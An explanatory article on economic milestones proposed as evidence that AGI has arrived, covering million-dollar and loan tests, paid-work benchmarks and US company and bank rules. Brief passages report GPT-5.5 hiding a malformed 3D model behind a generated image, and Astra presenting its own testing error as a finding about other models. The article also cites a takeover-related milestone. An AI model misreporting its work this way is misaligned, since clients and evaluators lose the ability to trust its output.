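# Economic milestones as evidence that artificial general intelligence has arrived

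## What is an economic milestone for AGI, and who has proposed one?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Researchers have mostly looked for it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. An economic milestone is a datable event in the real economy that someone proposes as evidence that AGI has arrived. One proposed milestone is an AI turning $100,000 into $1 million by selling goods online. Another is an AI borrowing money without a human co-signer, who would have to repay the loan if the AI did not. Such proposals go back at least to 2005 and have multiplied since 2023 along with AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and take actions over many steps, such as sending messages or making payments.

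### Three families of definition

People usually propose economic milestones to avoid an old dispute over what AGI means. *AGI*, a briefing from METR, a research group that measures AI abilities, quotes a 1997 definition from a paper on international security, under which AGI would be "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, a number of computer scientists took up the term around 2000 because they thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess, and they wanted to return to broadly capable machines. But robots kept struggling with doorknobs and laundry, and the common definitions gradually dropped physical work, leaving only what a person can do at a computer.

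Most current definitions concern cognitive ability. Benjamin Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* collects the prominent ones. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, defines AGI as AI that is as good as humans at nearly all the cognitive things humans do. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers proposed grading systems by how many tasks they can do and how well, with "competent AGI" meaning a system that matches the median skilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks. In 2025, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and more than twenty others split cognition into ten abilities and scored OpenAI's GPT-5 at 57 percent of the human level. These definitions are more precise than earlier ones, but they still depend heavily on unsettled choices. Scientific American pointed out that the DeepMind paper doesn't list the tasks or specify how many a system must do to count as general.

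A second family of milestones concerns work. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Highly autonomous" excludes a tool that needs a person to steer it. "Outperform" means that matching humans is not enough. "Most" requires a count, but the charter doesn't list the jobs to count or say whether to weigh them by hours or wages. "Economically valuable work" includes roofing and nursing as well as accountancy, though many people who cite the charter seem to have only desk work in mind. Todd takes the definition to mean that employers would rather hire the AI than a human for almost any job, and in the spring of 2026 he thought AI had clearly not reached that point.

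The third family of milestones is based on AI's effect on the whole economy. METR's examples are $100 billion in profits and world economic growth of 10 percent a year. It also mentions the related idea of "transformative AI", which would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did.

A system can satisfy one of these definitions and fail another. An AI that could do every task in an accountancy firm might well outperform the accountants, yet hardly affect the economy of a country that forbids software to sign accounts. Todd mentions the opposite case, an AI that is superb at scientific research but poor at most other jobs, which could transform the economy without being general. An economic milestone uses an event in the economy, the concern of the third family of definitions, as evidence of what an AI can do, the concern of the first. This inference is the weak point, because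 an event can happen, or fail to happen, for reasons that have little to do with ability.

### Has it already arrived?

In 2026 people who follow AI closely disagreed about whether AGI had already arrived. Early that year the venture capital firm Sequoia said it had, and its *2026* defines AGI simply as "the ability to figure things out". The firm's example is a founder who asks an agent to find someone to run relations with software developers. The agent searches job titles, finds them a poor signal, and looks for good conference talks instead. It then checks which speakers have an active following, and after 31 minutes has one name and a draft email. Sequoia admitted that agents at the time could work reliably for only about half an hour, and that investors have no special authority to define AGI. The writer Robin Sloan, whom Willison (2026) quoted in January, also said AGI had arrived.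 Sloan argued that "generality has been achieved" because language models, unlike earlier AI systems, are not limited to one purpose.

Todd answered no. His evidence, which predated the autumn's models, was that AI was superhuman at recalling information and expert at coding tasks of several hours, but worse than almost everyone at projects lasting more than a couple of days. He also worried that announcing AGI early, while life still looks normal, would lead the public to conclude that AGI was never a big deal.

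The debate intensified in September, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, spoke of "the AGI era". Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, then posted that "AGI has arrived", as Revell (2026) reported for Fox Business in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. The AGI Society objected in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man had given a definition, a test or a threshold. The research firm Forrester thought Huang's post sounded like marketing but agreed that AGI had arrived. Unlike most such declarations, Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* rests on criteria published in advance, in this case thirteen months earlier. Its main evidence is Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games without instructions. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the organisers' standard software around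 the model, and 99.9 percent with software that preserved its reasoning between moves.

A system at Forrester's first stage of AGI, which it calls "competent", works within a specific domain and under close supervision. Such a system would not meet the "highly autonomous" requirement in OpenAI's charter, and many people would say it isn't "general" either. In November Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about using AI, took a position somewhere in between. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in One Useful Thing, he called Anthropic's newest model "almost" AGI, under a definition that leaves out dealing with other people and most jobs.

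Much of this dispute is about what "AGI" means. Sequoia and Todd could watch an agent work for half an hour, agree on everything it did, and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra prefers a far more demanding milestone, a population of AIs that can sustain itself without humans.

This is why a datable event is appealing. People who disagree about what "general" means can still agree that a loan was made on a particular day. There is also the hope of avoiding what Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* calls the Great Cycle of AI Milestones, in which somebody proposes a test that only an intelligent machine could pass, a machine passes it, and people decide that the test never needed intelligence. The standard example is chess. In 1976 the mathematician I. J. Good thought a grandmaster-level chess program would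 bring us "within an ace" of machine ultra-intelligence, according to *What is AGI?* (2013) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Computers overtook the best human players about two decades later, but ultra-intelligence did not follow. An event involving real money looks harder to dismiss, although people could still dismiss it.

### Jobs, a million dollars and a loan

Nils Nilsson, one of the founding researchers of AI, made the first of these proposals in 2005. He wanted to replace the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a human from a machine by chatting with both by text. Under his "employment test", AI programs "must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans". The Foresight Institute reproduces the passage, which includes a sample of jobs from a public list of vacancies, such as paralegal, dishwasher, roofer's helper, and marriage and family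 counselor. Nilsson measured progress by the fraction of such jobs that machines can do acceptably, with whoever pays for the work presumably deciding what is acceptable. Human-level AI would do more or less all of them. He anticipated that colleagues might find this too hard, and replied that humans do all of those things.

Nilsson then changed the test so that machines would not actually have to take over the jobs; it would be enough to show that we could automate them. One of his reasons was that many of today's jobs will disappear anyway, as making buggy whips did. MIRI suggested listing economically important jobs and giving the machine a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving tests for a commercial driver's licence. This is sensible, but it no longer measures an economic event. A statistician could identify the year in which machines took over half of all jobs, but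 identifying the year in which they became able to do so would require exams, which turns the employment test into a very large benchmark.

In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who was then running a start-up called Inflection AI, proposed a milestone based on money rather than jobs. Chatbots could by then pass for human in conversation, but he thought this revealed little about what they could do, according to Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* (2023). His "modern Turing test" requires an AI to carry out the instruction "Go make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months", starting with $100,000. According to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, he said the AI would have to research and design products, deal with manufacturers and logistics hubs, negotiate contracts and run the marketing, all with minimal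 oversight.

Suleyman's test requires a tenfold rise in an account balance, to a million dollars, and anyone who can see the account can judge whether it has happened. He chose money for this reason. In a newspaper column that Today in the Markets reposted, he defended the million dollars as a heuristic that people grasp "in a split second". He proposed it as a test for "artificial capable intelligence", a stage on the way to AGI, though others often cite it as a test of AGI itself.

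In Suleyman's original test, "make $1 million" could mean sales or profit. A shop owner who starts with $100,000 and sells $1 million of goods at a 5 percent margin earns only $50,000 and ends up with $150,000. Suleyman's later versions resolve this ambiguity but loosen other conditions. *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that in January 2026, after his original two-year forecast had run out, he asked whether an agent could take $100,000 and "legally turn it into $1 million". This version omits the retail platform and the deadline.

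If the test doesn't require running a shop, an agent can pass largely by luck. If a hundred people each had an agent bet the whole sum on a gamble that pays tenfold one time in twelve, about eight of the agents would pass. Metatrends, an investor's newsletter, cites a bot called Truth Terminal in *Turn $100K into $1M autonomously* as proof that an agent can do this. The bot started with a $50,000 gift in Bitcoin and promoted a joke cryptocurrency, whose price then soared. It didn't design a product or deal with a manufacturer, so it would not have satisfied the 2023 instruction.

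Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, described an "economic Turing test" on Lenny's Podcast in July 2025. An employer takes on a worker for a month, or perhaps three, and then decides whether to keep them. If the employer decides to keep a worker that turns out to be a machine, the machine has passed for that job. Mann extended the test to a basket of jobs weighted by money, similar to the basket of goods statisticians use to measure inflation. He would say that transformative AI, a term he preferred to AGI, has arrived once machines pass for about half of that basket.

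The employer who acts as judge in Mann's test has good reason to be careful, because bad hires lose money. The employer also does not know that the worker may be a machine, so neither prejudice nor indulgence toward machines affects the judgment. Sequoia's "litmus test", that you can hire an agent, lacks this protection, since a customer who knows that the worker is software may buy it out of curiosity or because it costs a hundredth of a salary. However, concealment would be difficult outside an experiment. People who want a job have to show identification and prove that they may work, as the law professor Gillian Hadfield (2024) points out in *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents*. An AI has no such documents, so a human would have to let it use their identity, or the employer would have to skip the checks.

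Dan Shipper, who runs the media company Every, published his own test in the same month. *Toward a Definition of AGI* (2025) compares AI to an infant who can bear longer and longer separations from its parents, and describes AGI as "intelligence too valuable to shut off". Li's *The AGI Question Nobody Is Asking Correctly* gives the definition itself, that AGI arrives "when it makes economic sense to keep your agent running continuously". The evidence for this test is whether people leave their agents on, and the threshold is the point at which an agent's work is worth more than it costs to run. Each user who pays for an agent judges whether it has reached that point.

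Shipper's definition is attractive because nobody has to design an exam, and an agent that goes off course after an hour will not be worth paying for. But the threshold moves with the price of computing. If computing becomes ten times cheaper, an agent of the same ability may cross it. Continuous running also proves little by itself, since spam filters run day and night too. The definition therefore depends mostly on what counts as an "agent" and on the requirement, which Li attaches to it, that the system run around the clock without supervision.

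At the start of 2026, Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and educator, returned to the idea of using a human judge. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Ng (2026) complains that companies announce AGI by quietly lowering the standard for it, which misleads students choosing a subject and executives choosing investments. In his "Turing-AGI test", the subject is either an AI or a skilled professional, working at a computer with a web browser and video calls. A judge designs several days of work, such as training as a call centre operator and then taking calls with feedback. The subject does not know beforehand what the work will be. The AI passes if it does the job as well as the skilled human.

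Secrecy is the main strength of Ng's test. Developers tune their models, at least indirectly, to any test they can see, but they cannot tune to tasks that a judge has yet to invent. A weakness is that Ng does not say how many jobs an AI must be tested on. Matching a good call centre operator for three days would be impressive, but only as evidence about call centre work, and it is unclear how many such trials would show that an AI is general. The test is also not an economic milestone in the strict sense, because an AI could pass it in a laboratory without a contract or a paying customer. Ng would be happy to see every system fail, because he thinks that would reduce some of the hype about AGI.

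Under another proposal, which has no clear author, AGI has arrived when an AI obtains a line of credit with no human co-signer. The event is a credit agreement, the threshold is the absence of a guarantor, and the judge is a lender who stands to lose the money. Suleyman wanted to see strategy and execution, so he allowed occasional human help with verifying the bank account or signing legal documents. The credit-line milestone doesn't allow a human guarantor, and the quality of the AI's business plan matters only if it affects whether a lender will take the risk. The law must also allow the AI to borrow.

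It can be hard to say whether an AI agent completed a transaction on its own. The Paypers, a payments news site, reported that a company called Bank of Bots had announced a loan in which an AI agent submitted the application, signed with its own cryptographic key and received the funds, but a human had completed the identity checks.

### Who decides, whose money, who is bound, who loses

All of these events depend on both what an AI can do and the arrangements people have made around it. Four questions help separate the two: who decides, whose money it is, who is legally bound, and who bears the loss.

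A legal person is anything the law lets own property, make contracts and be sued. Humans, states and companies are all legal persons. Hadfield stresses companies because they show that the law can create legal persons when doing so is useful. A company has its own assets, and a customer can sue it without tracking down the shareholders. A principal is a person or company that is bound by what someone else does on its behalf. Lawyers call the one who acts for a principal an "agent", but an AI agent is software that may or may not be acting for anyone in the legal sense. The operator of an AI agent is the person or company that sets it up and can switch it off.

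Suppose a woman manages a clothes shop for a company that owns twenty. In August she orders 300 winter coats from a wholesaler at $80 each, with payment due in sixty days. She chooses the style and number within limits set by head office, but the $24,000 is the company's money. The contract binds the company, her principal, so the wholesaler cannot bill her. In common-law countries, it will often bind the company even if she exceeded a private spending limit, as long as the wholesaler had good reason to think she had the authority.

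If the winter is mild and half the coats don't sell, the company takes the loss. If the company goes bankrupt before paying the wholesaler, much of the loss falls on the wholesaler, and the shareholders lose only what they put in. The manager might lose a bonus or her job, but she does not owe anyone $24,000.

If the company replaces her with an AI agent and acts as its operator, the answer to the first question changes and the others stay much the same. They become less clear when the wholesaler cannot tell who the operator is. Hadfield warned in 2024 that the customer of an autonomous agent may be unable to find the human behind it, and that a court may hesitate to blame that human for conduct nobody could have foreseen. In that case the customer bears the loss, whatever the agent's abilities.

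The manager could also resign, rent the empty shop across the street, and take out a loan in her own name to fill it with coats. She would then make the decisions, spend the borrowed money, sign the contracts, and bear the first losses herself, but she would know no more about coats than she did the week before.

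## How does an economic event differ from a benchmark score as evidence?

People who design benchmarks try to hold everything constant except ability. An economic event also depends on law, money and luck, so how much it reveals about ability depends on how much those other factors contributed. For example, if the shop manager took an exam on the coat trade the day before she resigned and again the day after she opened her own shop, she would get about the same mark. A bank would treat her very differently on those two days, because on the second she would have rent to pay and no company supporting her.

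### What a benchmark score measures

A benchmark gives every AI system the same tasks and scoring rule, often with human scores for comparison. Anyone with access to the system can run the test again. Everybody can also see how often a system failed, such as on 38 of 100 problems.

Perhaps the most ambitious attempt to measure AGI this way is a ten-part test proposed by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025). *A Definition of AGI* defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The test covers ten abilities, such as mathematics, working memory and visual processing, each worth up to 10 points. They are taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built by studying which test results tend to go together. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 percent, and GPT-5 scored 57 percent.

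GPT-5 got all 10 points for mathematics and none for long-term memory storage, the ability to learn new things and retain them. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia. A system could score 90 in total with a zero for memory and still be badly impaired, so they want testers to publish all ten results as well as the total. They also say that workarounds can mask the weakness, as when a user gives a model all the past correspondence every time because it cannot remember last week. Discounting workarounds is reasonable in a test of the mind, but few employers would do it, because a bookkeeper with a terrible memory can still do the job well with excellent notes.

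Because a benchmark's tasks are fixed, developers can train on them. Hendrycks and colleagues write that AI companies sometimes "juice" their numbers by training on data very similar to the test, and they advise testers to rephrase the questions and check whether the score holds up. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on turning known software flaws into working attacks, the model got a perfect score on the ExploitBench benchmark, where an earlier OpenAI model had scored 78.5 percent. Because Astra might have encountered those flaws before, OpenAI also built a new version of the test, labelled June–August 2026.

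A benchmark's value as evidence also depends on its tasks. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out that benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade, and that designers often set the difficulty to separate new models from older ones. (The three work with Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.) Such a test can show rapid progress without showing how far the models still are from a competent human.

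Benchmark questions also tend to be clear, whereas in many jobs a good part of the work is figuring out what needs to be done. The clothes shop's manager gets a call from head office complaining about last winter and telling her to do better, not a table of past sales and a request for the profit-maximising number of coats.

Running a business can expose a system to people trying to cheat it, which an exam does not. Todd thought that in early 2026 AI was worse than almost all humans at running a vending machine while someone tried to scam it. He also guessed that a system could score 100 percent on the ten-part test and still fall short of AGI, because some abilities are hard to benchmark.

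An economic event also reflects the cost of mistakes. Suppose two agents each place 100 orders for the clothes shop. The first gets three slightly wrong, and the shop ends up with too many scarves. The second makes one mistake, ordering 3,000 coats at $80 each instead of 300. The second agent scores higher on a benchmark that counts correct orders, 99 to 97, but its mistake leaves the shop with a $240,000 bill for coats instead of a $24,000 one.

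### What real money adds, and what it takes away

Suppose an AI agent borrows $50,000 to stock a shop and repays it over three years. A supplier may send bad goods, a customer may falsely claim that a parcel never came, and a competitor may copy whatever sells. Nobody wrote these problems in advance, as they would for a benchmark, so the agent's developer could not have trained it on them. The agent has to cope with them until it has repaid the loan. The lender also has more reason to judge the agent carefully than most graders do, because it loses money if it is wrong.

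An economic event can't be rerun. If an agent running a shop repays its loan after three years, it may have chosen its stock well, or the winters may have been cold. A researcher would want to see the same three years with mild winters, and with the shop run by a human or by a simple rule, such as reordering whatever sold last month. If the simple rule would also have repaid the loan, the repayment is very weak evidence of the agent's ability. With a benchmark, she could make all these comparisons in an afternoon.

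Publicity makes the problem worse, since people may buy from a shop because an AI runs it. An operator can also help without telling anyone, for example by rewriting the agent's instructions after a bad week.

The most serious weakness of an economic event as evidence is probably that failures can go uncounted. If a hundred agents gamble for $1 million and eight of them win, the owners of the other 92 may well keep quiet, and the public sees only eight agents that seem brilliant. A benchmark would include the 92 failures in the score.

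Some products, such as the iPhone, earn a great deal of money without general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues give this as their reason for leaving economic value out of their definition of AGI. So before treating an economic event as evidence of AGI, one has to ask how likely it would have been without AGI.

### How far an event should move an estimate

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an event counts for or against a claim, in this case that AGI has arrived. It is the probability of the event if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means that the event was equally likely either way, so it is not evidence for or against the claim. The further the ratio is from 1, the stronger the evidence.

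To use the ratio, turn the starting estimate into odds, which are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Then multiply:

odds after the event = odds before the event × likelihood ratio

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AGI has arrived, which gives odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. She then learns that an AI has opened a bank account. She thinks this had a probability of 0.9 if AGI has arrived and 0.6 if it hasn't, because a cooperative bank and some paperwork might be enough without AGI. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, so her odds rise to 0.375. Her probability therefore rises a little, to 0.375 / 1.375, or about 27 percent.

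Suppose she learns instead that an AI has obtained an unsecured loan, meaning one with no collateral the lender could seize, based on its own record. She gives this a probability of only 0.5 if AGI has arrived, because the law may prevent such a loan, and 0.05 if it has not. The ratio of 10 raises her odds that AGI has arrived to 2.5, or a probability of about 71 percent.

She can also learn from an event not happening by an agreed date. The probability of no account is 0.1 with AGI and 0.4 without it, a ratio of 0.25, which lowers her probability that AGI has arrived to about 6 percent. The probability of no loan is 0.5 with AGI and 0.95 without it, a ratio of about 0.53, which lowers it to about 12 percent.

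| Event | Probability if AGI has arrived | Probability if it has not | Estimate if the event happens | Estimate if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI opens an account | 0.9 | 0.6 | 27% | 6% |
| An AI gets an unsecured loan on its own record | 0.5 | 0.05 | 71% | 12% |

*Illustrative figures, starting from an estimate of 20 percent.*

On these numbers, the account is weak evidence for AGI if it happens and strong evidence against it if it doesn't. The loan would be strong evidence for AGI if it happened, but the fact that no lender has yet given an AI unsecured credit is only weak evidence against it, because such a loan was unlikely by now even with AGI.

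If both events happen, the estimate should stay at 71 percent. An AI that has received a loan in its own name has presumably opened an account to receive it. The account was therefore nearly certain once the loan happened, with or without AGI, and adds no further evidence. Multiplying the two ratios would give 15 and an estimate of 79 percent, which is too high.

The result depends most on the 0.05, the probability of a loan without AGI, which is also the hardest figure to know. Suppose a lender wants the headline "first loan to an AI" and would write off the money as advertising. This might raise the probability of the loan to 0.7 with AGI and 0.4 without it. The ratio would then drop from 10 to 1.75, and the same loan would take the estimate to only 30 percent.

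Unreported failures have a similar effect. Suppose one application succeeds with probability 0.5 if AGI exists and 0.05 if it doesn't, twenty companies each submit an agent's application, and only a success makes the news. If the applications are independent, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent, without AGI and practically 100 percent with it. The likelihood ratio is then below 1.6, and news of a loan raises the estimate to about 28 percent, hardly more than the bank account did.

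The law can also make an event's absence uninformative. If banks may not open accounts for software, the probability of such an account is near zero with or without AGI, so its absence leaves the estimate at 20 percent.

### Ability or deployment?

People disagree about whether to count only what an AI is actually allowed to do. *Levels of AGI*, the 2023 paper by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind that introduced the "competent AGI" grade, argues that a definition should rest on a system's potential, not its deployment. Morris and colleagues write that if a system had to be in use to qualify, the answer would also depend on obstacles that aren't technical, such as the law, public acceptance, ethics and safety. In The Decoder's summary, it should be enough to demonstrate that the system can do the required tasks at the required level.

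The argument is right about absent events, as the case of the forbidden bank account shows. It also avoids a safety problem. If a system had to be in use before it counted as AGI, a company would have to release a possibly dangerous system before anyone could decide whether it was AGI.

A test can demonstrate that an AI solves a physics problem, but it is much harder to demonstrate that an AI could run a business for a year without having it do so. Morris and colleagues want the tests to consist of tasks that people value in the real world. The more lifelike such a test becomes, the more it needs real customers, real money, and permission to use them.

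The legal limits can be partly avoided, because many of them concern who is bound and who bears the loss. A company can be bound and bear the loss while an AI makes every decision, as with the agent that replaces the shop manager. The law therefore does much more to stop an AI from borrowing in its own name than to stop anyone from testing whether it would spend the money well. Google DeepMind has meanwhile kept to tests of cognition. Its follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), proposes a cognitive framework because a lack of empirical grounding often leads people to underestimate or overhype today's tools.

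In Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra's milestone is a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants and robots they depend on, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely "if every human being suddenly dropped dead". Robots would have to keep the power on and eventually mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the chips and put up the buildings. At the start of 2026, she thought such a system might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten.

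Cotra accepts that an AI might be capable of all this and still miss her milestone because people had not put it to work. If humans still looked after the power plants when they all died, the AIs might not get robots into place before the grid failed. She calls this dependence on deployment "a feature rather than a bug" because she expects AI companies and chip factories to race to automate once AIs can do every part of their own production. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would hold up adoption inside the industry for more than a couple of years. Someone who rejects that prediction disagrees with her about the future, not just about the meaning of a word.

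This is convincing for Cotra's purpose. She wants to know whether AIs could take over the world, which depends partly on whether the robots are already in place. AIs that wiped out humanity while humans still ran the power grid would also destroy themselves, because they would lose their electricity.

Her argument is less convincing as a defence of other economic milestones. Part of her case for quick adoption is that the AI industry is not "a highly regulated consumer-facing industry", but banking is. A two-year gap between ability and use may be plausible in a chip factory racing its rivals, but we can infer little from it about how long a bank would take to lend to software, or a legislature to allow it.

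Even inside the AI industry, physical work may lag by more than two years. According to Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), robots can already do three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, though mostly in limited settings. They can compete with human workers on cost for only 0.3 percent of job tasks, and if robot prices fall as they have in the past, that share will take 40 years to reach 10 percent. Cotra could reply that advanced AI would make robots cheaper much faster than past trends suggest, and that a company in a race will pay extra for speed. That may be right, but her forecast then depends on robot prices as well as AI's abilities.

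Cotra's milestone is also hard to date, although she proposed it because it is concrete. The test supposes that everyone on Earth dies, so nobody can run it. Observers would have to estimate whether the AIs would survive, and Cotra expects a period in which it will be unclear how replaceable the last few human workers are.

Morris and colleagues have the better argument on the narrower question of whether AGI has arrived, because a law that keeps an AI out of a bank does not make it less intelligent. Deployment is still useful evidence, especially where only a lack of ability would prevent it.

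### Tests built from paid work

Some researchers have tried to combine the realism of paid work with the controls of a benchmark. They collect jobs professionals do for money, give them to an AI, and have people compare the results.

One of these tests is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which covers 44 mostly digital occupations with large total wages in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, which are modelled on their own work and take an expert seven hours on average. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a price quote for a possible client. For 220 of the tasks, experts from the same occupation compared unlabelled pieces of work and chose the one they preferred.

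The best system in the first round was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. In 47.6 percent of comparisons, graders judged its work at least as good as the human expert's. Patwardhan and colleagues admit that graders may have recognised some systems by their style despite the labels, and that Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Brand and Burnham (2026) report in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74 percent by February 2026.

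An AI with this result could not replace three out of four experts, because GDPval's instructions contain everything the worker needs to know and the system gets one attempt with no chance to ask a question. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave the models less context, the results got worse. Brand and Burnham of Epoch AI think that even a perfect score would mean that people delegate more and spend more of their time planning and checking, as programmers already do. They also found that about 5 percent of the tasks assume a date that has since passed. One task is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier now that the period has ended.

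The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is harder. It contains 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already done for clients on the online marketplace Upwork. The projects took the freelancers 29 hours and paid $633 on average, though half paid $200 or less. One project was to make a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations of their features. Human evaluators look at the client's brief and both versions of the work, then decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The "automation rate" is the share of projects that pass.

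In October 2025 the best agent completed 2.5 percent of the projects, or about six. GPT-5, which scored 57 points on the ten-part test of cognition, completed 1.7 percent. So a system can have more than half of the measured abilities of an educated adult and still be almost useless as a freelancer, because clients will not pay for partly finished work. Scale AI, which helped build the index, reports on its web page *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* that 45.6 percent of the failures involved poor quality and 35.7 percent involved incomplete work, such as truncated videos.

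The setup probably explains part of the low score. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had an hour per project and little of the relevant software. The organisers later improved these conditions, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4 percent.

The score then rose quickly. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Anthropic's Fable 5 at 15.8 percent. By then an agent had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised its drafts as a demanding client would. The Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 led the ranking on 10 November with 41.3 percent, nearly twice the 21.3 percent of the runner-up, Claude Opus 5.5. Because the setup changed, not all of the rise from 2.5 percent reflects better models,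 but it is hard to attribute a sixteenfold increase in 13 months to longer deadlines.

How people score the index matters nearly as much as which model they test. The Center for AI Safety tried to save money by having an AI judge the work. The AI judge, which the researchers had tuned on older models, gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9 percent, while human evaluators gave it 6.25 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom and supply a 3D model and photorealistic pictures. It built a malformed 3D model and covered this up by submitting an attractive picture from an image generator. A judge has to open the 3D file to catch this.

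A real client would catch the fake too, perhaps after paying, and would not hire that freelancer again. In the index, the fake counted against GPT-5.5 no more than an honest failure would have. The organisers also left out work that needs contact with the client, so the index includes no haggling and no last-day changes to the brief. They excluded physical work and anything whose results take a long time to judge, like improving a website's position in search results, so, as Welingelichte Kringen pointed out, 41 percent of these projects is not 41 percent of all remote work.

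Epoch AI tested AI on its own staff's jobs, such as planning research and designing graphics. In October 2026, Hong and colleagues reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the standards that Epoch applies to its employees, but every task would still have gone back for revision. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs produced nothing, and it then reported the missing answers as a finding about those models. The researchers dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time and Epoch now partly automates it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reports tests of six models, including those two newer models, and none met the standard.

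These results suggest why scores can climb for a long time before the economy changes. Work that is 65 percent right saves an employer some time, but someone still has to find and fix the errors. Once a model gets a task fully right most of the time, the employer can stop checking, and the time saved jumps.

Freelancers seem to be in the repair stage. In a survey of digital freelancers for PYMNTS's *The Wage to Wallet™ Index*, 45 percent said they had more work than a year earlier and 15 percent said they had less. Clients had asked 36.6 percent of them to fix or finish something an AI had made, and 28.7 percent to lower their rates because AI could do the work more cheaply. A survey of working freelancers may miss those who have given up, so the true picture is probably somewhat worse. In *Work at the Frontier*, published on 10 November, the same day as that Remote Labor Index ranking, OpenAI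 and Upwork reported larger budgets for AI-related projects and a shift in the kinds of work clients want.

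## Can an AI hold a bank account or own a company?

AI agents already register companies and operate bank accounts in the United States, but nobody has shown that an AI owns either. Software is not a legal person under US law. Banks must also identify the people behind a company before opening its account, a process known as KYC ("know your customer"). When a firm announces that an AI has opened an account, the agent has usually done the paperwork using identity details that a human supplied.

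### What a company needs before it gets an account

Suppose the shop manager who went into business for herself wants to put her coat shop into a limited liability company, or LLC. The owners of an LLC, called members, are protected from its debts as shareholders are, and they write most of its internal rules themselves. She has to deal with a state office, the tax authority and a bank.

To form a company, a founder files a short form with the state, giving the company's name and the address of somebody in the state who will accept legal papers, and pays a fee. States generally don't check who the owners are, and someone else may file for the founder. An AI agent can do almost all of this. In April 2026, doola, a business that sets up companies, announced a service in which an agent collects the details for a Wyoming LLC in conversation and passes them on (doola, 2026). The human founder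 then follows a link and pays.

The company also needs a tax number, called an employer identification number (EIN), from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The applicant has to name a "responsible party", someone who controls the company and manages its money. According to the IRS's *Responsible parties and nominees*, this must be a person, not another entity, unless the applicant is a government body. Nominees, who have only limited authority to help set the company up, do not qualify, so the manager could not simply list a friend. The IRS normally asks for the responsible party's Social Security number or individual taxpayer number, and the State of Connecticut's *IRS Information* adds that an individual who can legally bind the company must sign the form. An AI can fill in the form but cannot truthfully name itself as the responsible party.

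The bank asks for the most information. *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers*, a federal rule in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, requires a bank to identify each individual who owns 25 percent or more of the company, and also one individual with "significant responsibility to control, manage, or direct" it. Even if nobody owns 25 percent, the company must name someone under the control requirement. According to FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026), guidance from the Treasury bureau that fights money laundering, this person must be a high-level official who is responsible for how the organization is run. The bank collects the name, date of birth, address and identity number of each of these people, who can number from one to five. An individual who opens the account for the company certifies that the information is correct.

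Some companies are exempt, such as those listed on a stock exchange, and the rules have loosened this year. Since February, banks have had to check a company's owners only when it first opens an account or when something casts doubt on the earlier information, FinCEN announced. In August, the U.S. Treasury ended a separate requirement that American companies report their owners to the government (*FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2026). Neither change ends the requirement to identify a human when a new company opens its first account.

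The checks are not very deep, however. FinCEN lets a bank accept a photocopy of an identity document and rely on the company's statements unless the bank knows of a reason for doubt. The bank does not have to investigate who really runs the business. If the manager left an AI agent to run it, the bank might not notice for months. So an open account is poor evidence that a bank examined an AI and approved it as a customer.

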